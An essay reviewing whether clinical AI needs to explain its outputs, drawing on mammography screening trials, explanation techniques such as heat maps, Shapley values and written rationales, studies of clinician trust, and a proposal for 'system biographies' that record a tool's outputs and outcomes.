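When software gives no reason for its output, how easily a clinician can supply one depends on what she can see for herself. If the software marks a small star-shaped mass, the radiologist can find her reason on the film within seconds. The older tool caused more trouble when it marked something that looked harmless, because the radiologist then had to explain why she ignored it.

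*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the ScreenTrustMRI trial used AI to identify women at high risk of breast cancer despite clear mammograms. Those who had an extra MRI scan had what the trial called "early detection failure" at less than a fifth of the rate of those who did not. A doctor could now justify such a scan by citing the trial, even though nothing visible on the mammogram would support it.

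The conclusion is therefore too strong. Clinicians need accounts, but the software does not have to generate them. Procter and colleagues themselves treat a system's validation results as a kind of formal account, and those results come from the people who test the system.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think good test results are all anyone should ask of a clinical AI system. Medicine often works this way already. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Doctors also often cannot say exactly what led them to a judgement. On this view, a hospital that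 accepts a less accurate system because it insists on explainable software puts its patients at risk for no benefit.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position by examining explanation techniques. They doubt that current techniques can deliver the trust and transparency that supporters promise, and they would prefer rigorous validation. A related view in philosophy, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* applies this approach to cases such as a physician who believes that a sepsis predictor is trustworthy. If she had formed that belief reliably, it would be justified even if she didn't know how the predictor works.

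The comparison with drugs supports this side less than it seems to. A doctor who prescribes aspirin may not know the mechanism, but she knows the dose, the side effects and which patients should avoid it, and the tablet will be the same next year, whereas software can change under the same name. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara, a screening tool. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, and the older one to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. A single overall accuracy figure would hide both the change between versions and the weakness on interval cancers. A supporter of validation could still accept all this and ask for more detailed test results rather than explanations.

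A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for that side. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than other people, and the data supported this, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it would have sent home people who needed that treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. A trial of the network in real use would probably also have exposed the problem, but only by putting asthmatic patients in danger.

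Clinicians must also answer for their decisions. "The software is accurate and I followed it" may be a good enough answer in many situations, just as a doctor can cite a blood test without explaining the chemistry. It is less useful when the clinician and the software disagree. Suppose a tool with an excellent record gives a film a high score for abnormality and an equally reliable radiologist sees nothing wrong. Their records don't settle which is right about this film. Two radiologists who disagreed would point to what they had seen and try to persuade each other, but a radiologist can't do this with a tool that gives only a score.

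*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate how a system works can still help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI, and can make the clinician and the software more accurate together. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all clinical AI that lacks explanations. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, because a clinician who makes the decision can weigh the software's record against what she sees in the patient, and nobody makes that check when the software decides alone.

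### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides the strongest evidence against the need for explanations. The software gave scores and marks without reasons, and screening improved. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read.

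In the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an older version of the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas and scored each from 1 to 98. Readers could see the overall score from the start, but they read the images before turning on the marks. The trial team told them to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

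The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
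| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the radiologists found 76 more cancers and did 44% fewer readings, with almost no change in the rate of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, roughly 82 with AI support against 93 without, could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. Two non-randomised studies cited by *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also found that AI support raised cancer detection, by 17% and 18%.

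These results are evidence that clinicians can make good use of AI that gives no reasons. They also weaken Procter and colleagues' suggestion that the older tool failed partly because it could not explain its marks.

The MASAI readers did have other kinds of account, however. They could look at a marked area and judge it. When two radiologists read a film, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region, and either could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting. Because of the instruction about the top 1%, a radiologist could justify recalling one of those women by pointing to the protocol, a gambit of compliance in Bittner's sense, but had to be able to explain why the finding was a false alarm in order to clear her.

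On the other hand, AI support removed some of the accounts that radiologists usually give each other. Each woman's films were read about 1.15 times on average, compared with 2.07 in the standard group, so most never reached a second radiologist who could question the first. Judging by the results, this did no harm overall. Fuller accounts from the AI might have helped readers find more cancers or clear more healthy women, but this trial can't show whether they would have, because every reader in the AI group had the same kinds of scores and marks.

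The trial also covered only one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software, so clinics elsewhere can't take it as proof that the tool will work for them. According to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the NHS has begun recruiting for England's own trial, EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

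*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey of Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, while MASAI was under way. Of the 105 radiologists surveyed, 47 replied. Among these, 25 said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 18 were uncertain. One commented that AI was fairly trustworthy on easy cases but much less so when the breast tissue was harder to assess.

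Thirty-five of the 47 said that knowing what in the image had caused a score would help them decide whether to trust it. Marks like those in MASAI provide part of this information, since they show where the software found something suspicious but not why. Twenty-eight wanted to know what change in the image would change the score. The most popular item, with 39 supporters, was information about how the system kept learning after its introduction, and the least popular, with 17, was the underlying code. These answers show what radiologists think would help them, which may differ from what would improve their reading. Nearly half of the 47 had never used AI at work.

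The respondents disagreed about how much of this was their job. Some thought they should not have to consider such details once a system was certified as a medical device, and one pointed out that few radiologists understand the physics and algorithms behind an MRI scan either. Others wanted proof from their own clinic, and one wrote, "You need to test the system on your own material first."

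## Explanations of an AI system's outputs

Three-quarters of the radiologists who answered the Swedish survey wanted to know what in an image had caused its score. Engineers usually try to explain a score by applying a separate technique to the outputs of a system that has already been trained. A local explanation covers a single output, such as a score of 9 for one woman's mammogram. A global explanation describes how the system behaves as a whole, for instance by ranking the measurements that most affect its scores across thousands of patients. A radiologist deciding whether to recall the woman needs a local explanation, while a hospital choosing between products may learn more from a global one.

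Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a clinician. An explanation can easily have one without the other. A faithful explanation of the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk would have listed asthma as a reason for the low score. Doctors would have found that absurd, which would have exposed the fault. An explanation that pointed to the patient's normal oxygen level would have looked sensible and hidden the fault.

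Clinicians can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its fidelity, because they don't know what the system did. Engineers can test fidelity, for example by blanking out the area that an explanation highlights and checking whether the output changes. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness* (2023), a case study on rectal cancer, argues that an explanation should convince physicians only when the prediction behind it is also safe and fairly certain.

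### Heat maps

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, the most common technique. Grad-CAM suits networks that pass an image through many layers, each producing a stack of grids. Each grid records where one visual pattern, such as an edge or a texture, occurs in the image.

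1. The network processes the X-ray and produces a score for pneumonia.
2. The software takes the grids from the last layer that still keeps track of position.
3. For each grid, it calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in that grid rose slightly. The average of these figures becomes the grid's weight.
4. It multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the results together and discards anything below zero.
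5. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and displays it in colour.

The last grids are coarse, often only seven squares by seven, so the coloured patch can cover much of a lung. The map also shows which area influenced the network but not what in that area did so. A bright patch at the base of the left lung would look the same whether the network had responded to an infection, an old scar or a drainage tube. Occlusion is a more direct method, in which the software covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score changes.

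### Shapley values

Many clinical systems work on tables of measurements instead of images, and Shapley values are a popular way to explain their outputs. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. In a clinical model, it divides the change in estimated risk among the patient's features.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month. Its estimate is 10% with neither of two features known, 20% with only feature A (say, a previous emergency admission), 15% with only feature B (say, kidney disease), and 35% with both. Together the features add 25 percentage points, but the share attributed to each depends on which one the model receives first.

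| Order | Points that A adds | Points that B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 15 (from 20% to 35%) |
| B, then A | 20 (from 15% to 35%) | 5 (from 10% to 15%) |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

The Shapley value is the average, so A gets 15 points and B gets 10. With more features, the software averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the model's estimate when it has only the features in the set S, and n is the number of features, the value for feature i is

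φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

The values always add up to the total change, here 15 + 10 = 25, so they are easy to show as a bar chart. But A adds only 10 points on its own and B only 5, and the other 10 appear only when the patient has both. The method splits those 10 equally, so a doctor looking at the bars cannot tell that B adds three times as much in patients who also have A. She might also assume that the estimate would drop by 15 points without A, when it would drop by 20, from 35% to 15%.

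Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The explanation therefore depends on which patients it uses. If they came from an intensive care unit, the starting estimate might be 30% instead of 10%, and the explanation for the same patient would be quite different. Filling gaps this way can also create implausible patients unlike any the model was trained on, such as someone with kidney failure and perfect kidney tests. Because 30 features can form more than a billion sets, which would take too long to compute, the software usually approximates the result.

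Even an exact Shapley value describes only the model. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug may get a large value for raising the predicted risk, although stopping it would harm those patients.

LIME, a related technique, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Its fidelity depends on how well a simple formula can imitate the model near that case. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes LIME as local and SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, as global. But each set of Shapley values explains one output, so SHAP gives a global explanation only when someone combines the values across many patients.

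### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might show a nurse that a patient who scored above the threshold for review would have scored below it with a lactate of 1.8 instead of 2.6. The software searches for inputs that produce the other result while staying as close as possible to the patient's real data. With images, a second network can generate a version of the X-ray that the first network would classify as normal, and the doctor compares it with the original.

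Counterfactuals suit people who think about what would change their mind, and 28 of the 47 Swedish radiologists had asked for something similar. In the largest study that Ud Din and colleagues found, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two other techniques. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts. One weakness is that several small changes may each reverse the same output. A nurse who sees only the change in lactate may not realise that a slightly lower heart rate would also have reversed it.

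Another technique finds similar past cases. The software turns each image into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for a library of images with known diagnoses, and displays the closest matches, which doctors can check by eye. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that retrieved only images with the same diagnosis as the AI's prediction. If the software has wrongly classified a harmless mole as melanoma, this search returns only melanomas, even if the best match in the library is another harmless mole. A hospital's own searchable record of earlier outputs and their outcomes, one part of a system biography, could retrieve cases with any diagnosis.

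### Written rationales

Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose. These are the easiest kind to read, but their fidelity is particularly hard to judge, partly because two quite different arrangements produce similar text.

A language model can be used to explain another system's output. Xu and colleagues trained a network to classify skin images, then had GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, write reasons for the network's predictions. GPT-4V could describe a mole, but it was writing in support of a prediction the network had already made. When the network misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation looked like good evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

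A model can also write out its reasoning step by step before giving a diagnosis, a format known as chain of thought. Each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so the written steps can influence the diagnosis, but they may still leave out what decided it. Researchers can check by changing only one detail of a case, such as the patient's sex. If the diagnosis changes and the rationale never mentions sex, the rationale is not faithful.

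Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, acknowledge that earlier research has found explanations to be unfaithful to a model's decision, and so of little help in verifying its reasoning. Their own trial recorded whether each explanation was correct but did not test whether it was faithful. Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate explanations for correctness and informativeness. An explanation could be both correct and informative and still omit the detail that produced the answer.

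### A biased model with honest heat maps

In a 2023 JAMA study with 457 participants, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants worked in hospitals across 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes them as physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

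Each participant read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with it. The AI was reasonably accurate in three of the six. In the other three, the researchers had deliberately built in a bias, for example by making the model predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. McKnight's Senior Living reports that 231 participants saw only the predictions and 226 also saw heat maps.

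Unaided clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows changes from that baseline. The final figure combines the 11.3-point fall with the 2.3-point recovery that Healthcare Dive attributes to the heat maps.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

The recovery was not statistically significant. The heat maps added about two points with either model, which is very little compared with the harm the biased predictions did.

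The heat maps for the biased model seem to have shown accurately what it relied on. Where it had relied on age, they highlighted low bone density and other features outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To use such a map, a clinician would have had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that the model was responding to thin bone and therefore to age, and conclude that its prediction was worthless. Few were likely to reason this way, since about two-thirds of the participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased. An engineer who looked through a hundred of these maps would probably have spotted the pattern, but a doctor with one patient has much less evidence. Heat maps may therefore be more useful for auditing a system than for deciding about a patient.

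The study used written cases, and participants saw only three biased predictions each. Staff who worked with such a model for months might learn to distrust it. The paper also suggests that images might be a poor way to show what a model is doing and that text might work better.

### Written reasons for lay people and doctors

Xu and colleagues tested text explanations in two experiments, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its predictions and its confidence in them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only this or also a heat map, similar images or a rationale by GPT-4V. They also varied whether people gave a first answer before seeing the AI's.

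Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

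Every added explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Written rationales had the largest effect, about one and a half times that of the bare prediction, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times in six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, people with written rationales would do worse than people with no AI when the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. The break-even point for the bare prediction would be almost the same, at about 63%. The rationales therefore increased the effect of both good and bad advice without helping people tell them apart.

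People were also more likely to accept the AI's correct predictions when given a written rationale than when given heat maps or similar images, and the difference was clearest where the dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is consistent with people judging explanations by plausibility alone, since a vague statement about irregular borders is true of many moles.

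The average gain of six points also looks less impressive because most of it came from harmless moles. Accuracy improved by about 11 points on those but, since half the images were melanomas, by only about one point on melanomas. In practice, missing a melanoma is a much worse mistake than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 images of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. This task was much harder. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and with AI this rose by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the written rationale (17.7 points), although chance could explain that difference. Wrong predictions did almost no harm, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their training to resist them.

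Another possible reason is that the doctors were already wrong almost nine times in ten, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. The lay people started out much more accurate and had more to lose. The researchers tried to allow for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same images as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the comparison cannot show how doctors would cope with wrong advice on cases they usually get right. Alberdi and colleagues' mammography experiment included such cases, and there the experts appeared to do worse.

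One advantage of written rationales was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can refer the patient or ask a colleague.

It also mattered whether doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own. When they did, written rationales increased the share of deferential doctors by 19 points, more than any other format did. Xu and colleagues counted a doctor as deferential if she was correct only on cases that the AI also got right. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, although final accuracy was about the same in either order. However, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed one study on this question, in which clinicians did better when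 the AI's recommendation came first.

The skin experiments left out the patient's history and examination, and the researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model with more cautious wording might mislead fewer people. But the situation in these experiments is common enough. As Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out, a doctor whose patient arrives convinced by an AI's wrong answer has to diagnose the problem and also change the patient's mind.

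### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues got the most encouraging result for written explanations. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists worked without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, the differential diagnosis listed five possibilities with a short reason for each, and the chain of thought set out the reasoning step by step.

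Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard output. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the written reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes.

Their data support that explanation only partly. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the standard output followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The reasoning was therefore no better than the standard output at keeping radiologists from following a wrong diagnosis. Its advantage was mainly over the five-item list, where radiologists followed the model's wrong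 first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. A list of five may seem complete, so that a doctor stops looking for a sixth possibility.

Radiologists also didn't seem to care much whether the reasoning was sound. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it didn't. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and paid little attention to the explanation.

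Part of these radiologists' advantage came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, although this comparison also excluded the cases on which the formats differed most. The experiment is good evidence that the format of an AI's answer matters, but weaker evidence that the reasoning itself helps people check it.

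### What "more trust" shows

Ud Din and colleagues grouped the studies in their review by what the researchers measured. The table counts only studies with a dedicated measure, such as a questionnaire or an accuracy test. Safety here means whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
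| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 studies. Higher trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the system too little, and only six studies tested safety in a way that could help show whether they had. In one of these, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The two studies with good results both used explanations meant to slow people down or set opposing arguments side by side.

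*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it came with explanations. Neither change shows that the diagnoses were better. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with AI explanations in the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how much they trusted the AI but had no significant effect on their accuracy. They trusted the AI most with highlighted text, which the researchers had predicted would score lowest. Accuracy had little room to vary, because the doctors were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable version of the AI.

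Some studies of clinicians' decisions compare clinicians who have AI and explanations with clinicians who have neither, so their results don't isolate the effect of the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 35 neurosurgeons as an example of a positive effect of explanations. The neurosurgeons' accuracy on 25 brain scans rose from 82.5% without help to 88.5% with AI and heat maps. But it was 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, so the heat maps added less than one point, which was not significant.

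*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also found mixed results. Of 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding and accuracy. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, and found less benefit from explanations. Of the 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations worked as they should, lowering clinicians' trust in the AI when its answer was wrong.

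Small samples may account for some of this difference. The median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had ten clinicians, and about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias. In one of the few stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed AI explanations. More detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

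Clinicians may not notice when they have misunderstood an AI system's output. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood different types of output. Asking clinicians whether an explanation was clear is therefore closer to measuring how plausible it seemed than how well they understood it.

### What people ask for

Despite these results, professionals want explanations. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 people in Romania about AI in dental care. Of the respondents, 84.3% rated the importance of AI explaining its decisions clearly at 8 out of 10 or higher, and 87.8% would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it.

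The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited people from professions they considered relevant, and only 52.6% of respondents were dental professionals. A quarter were lawyers, and the others were forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. Only about a quarter of respondents had attended a course or conference on AI. Their answers are better read as opinions about how dentistry ought to work than as accounts of using these tools.

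People also don't always act on such principles. The lay people in the skin experiments followed GPT-4V's reasoning even though they could not verify it. Patients who say in a questionnaire that they insist on verifiable reasoning may still be satisfied with a fluent explanation when they are in a clinic.

The Romanian question was about verification, though, which an on-screen explanation does not provide by itself. A dentist can check a claim about a shadow on an X-ray by looking at the tooth, but she can't check whether the shadow led the software to recommend a filling. Testing is closer to verification than most of the techniques described above, and respondents were just as keen on it. Of those surveyed, 91.3% thought that developers should test systems on diverse groups of patients before authorities approve them.

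### Reliability information instead of explanations

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, think developers have been trying to meet the wrong need. In their view, physicians mainly need a way to judge how far to rely on each piece of advice, and after-the-fact explanations are a poor way to provide it. They propose "reliability metadata", a set of indicators that describe the system's general record and its likely reliability for the patient at hand.

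- A calibrated confidence score matches the system's actual success rate. Of all the cases to which it attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out to be right.
- An out-of-distribution alert warns that a case differs from the data on which the developers trained the system, as a child's X-ray would in a tool for adults.
- Relevant reference cases let the physician compare the patient with others.

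These indicators fit the idea of calibrated trust much better than a heat map does, because they bear directly on whether the system is likely to be right about a particular patient. Clinicians could also cite them when colleagues question a decision, which would be a more specific answer than the tool's overall record.

The proposal rests on argument, and experiments so far give it only modest support. Jackson and colleagues found just two studies on telling clinicians how certain an AI is. In one, the information improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI expressed high certainty, possibly because people stopped checking. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help non-experts. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the AI's confidence, yet lay people given nothing else still lost 14.6 points when the AI was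 wrong, and those also shown similar images lost more. These results don't refute the proposal, because it is for physicians and because a search that can return only images with the predicted diagnosis is a poor version of a reference case. But they suggest that showing the AI's confidence and a few similar images will not be enough on its own.

Jabbour and colleagues' biased model would be a harder test. A system that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia could give that diagnosis a very high confidence score in an 85-year-old, and an alert for unfamiliar patients would not go off if the training data included plenty of people that age. Confidence scores could be well calibrated across all patients and still be far too high for the oldest. A hospital could detect this only by comparing the system's predictions for older patients with their eventual diagnoses, which requires a record of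 both.

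## System biographies

A system biography would record an AI system's outputs alongside the eventual diagnoses and the notes of the staff who used it. In the mammography research, each reader remembered part of this history. A written biography would combine the whole department's cases and add the outcomes, which a reader may never hear about.

### What the record contains

Procter and colleagues outline system biographies in a few paragraphs, without specifying a format. Their outline covers the system's outputs, the true diagnosis once known, and how staff used the system throughout a patient's care, including which explanations they consulted and how they justified their decisions. Each entry also needs the software version, because an update can change the outputs. An entry for one woman at breast screening might look like this.

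| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Four X-ray images, the woman's age, the make of X-ray machine |
| Output | A score of 9 out of 10 and one mark in the left breast |
| Software version | 2.1, installed in March |
| Explanation shown | A heat map of the marked area |
| What the user did, and why | Cleared the woman: "calcified artery, unchanged since last visit" |
| Outcome, when known | No cancer at the next screening |

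If the reader had missed a cancer, an auditor would need the heat map to judge whether it had drawn her attention to the wrong place. The auditor would also need her reason for clearing the mark, because "cleared" alone could mean that she judged it harmless or that she never looked at it.

Hospitals already hold related records that serve other purposes. A patient record covers one person, so it contains her diagnosis but can't show how the software performed on other women. A raw event log, which software writes automatically, might show that a score appeared at 10:42 and that the reader closed the case at 10:44, but not the reason for the decision or the patient's outcome. A model card is the developer's summary of a system's purpose and test results, usually from patients elsewhere. A hospital could compile much of a biography from its patient records and event logs, though Procter and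 colleagues leave open how to link the biography to the patient record.

### Checking a new case against old ones

Suppose again that the software gives a film a high score and the radiologist sees nothing wrong. She searches the biography for similar films and finds 40 with known outcomes. The software was right about 34 of them, or 85%.

Forty cases is a small sample, so the software's true success rate on such films could be noticeably higher or lower. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the software was right in a share p of n cases, the two ends of the interval are

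( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96. For 34 out of 40, the interval runs from about 71% to 93%. If the search had found only four similar films and the software had been right about all of them, the success rate would be 100%, but the interval would run from about 51% to 100%. Software that is right only two times in three would still get four in a row about one time in five. It would take 35 correct answers out of 35 to raise the lower end to 90%, so the screen should show the count and the interval next to the percentage.

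The radiologist also needs the figure for the output she is looking at. Suppose the software had called 30 of the 40 films normal, 29 of them correctly, and ten suspicious, five of them correctly. The total is still 34 out of 40, but the software called her film suspicious, so the figure she needs is five out of ten, with an interval of about 24% to 76%. Although 50% is much lower than 85%, it would still be a strong reason to recall the woman, since only about three in ten of the women recalled in the Swedish trial had cancer.

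A search that finds no matches is also useful because, as Procter and colleagues point out, the case may be an outlier, for which the software's output is less reliable. Search software normally returns the closest images it has, however different they are, so designers would have to set a limit on how different an image can be and still count as a match. Procter and colleagues also suggest including the system's training cases in the search. This would help to identify outliers, but those cases shouldn't count towards the success rate, because software usually does better on examples it was trained on.

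### Learning from colleagues and answering for decisions

Staff could learn the system's strengths and weaknesses faster from the notes than from their own experience. A new radiologist might find that five colleagues had dismissed marks near the edge of the breast as skin folds, and that one of them had been wrong.

Procter and colleagues also want the biography to serve as an official record of how staff reached their decisions. If the clinic cleared a woman who later turned out to have cancer, the hospital could look up what the software displayed and what the radiologist consulted and wrote. Auditors could search all of these records for signs that the system's performance had changed.

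Notes that help colleagues may be of little use to auditors, just as the files in Garfinkel's psychiatric clinic served the staff but not outsiders. A note such as "Artery, old" would be enough for the radiologist next door but not for a lawyer. Procter and colleagues note that the paper forms in breast screening already had to serve both groups, and that their fixed fields helped. A biography could serve both by combining a short menu of reasons, which auditors can count, with free text for colleagues.

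Using a biography in a multidisciplinary team meeting would be harder, because nurses and surgeons would need to recognize a competent reading of it. If someone says the software has always been right about patients like this one, a colleague should ask how many such patients there were.

### Similar-image search for pathologists

Pathologists who are unsure about a biopsy often look for similar images in textbooks or online. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a Google prototype that did this search for them. It represented each image as 128 numbers, which work like coordinates, and compared these numbers to find similar images. It displayed each match with its diagnosis.

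Three pathologists helped to design SMILY over several months. They wanted control over what counted as similar, because a feature that matters in one case may be a distraction in the next. It therefore let users crop the image to one region, or pick out good results and ask for more like them. Users could also move a slider for a concept such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To make a slider, pathologists labelled images with and without the concept, and the software calculated the direction from one group to the other in the 128 coordinates. Moving the slider shifted the search in that direction. Twenty labelled images gave almost the same direction as the full set.

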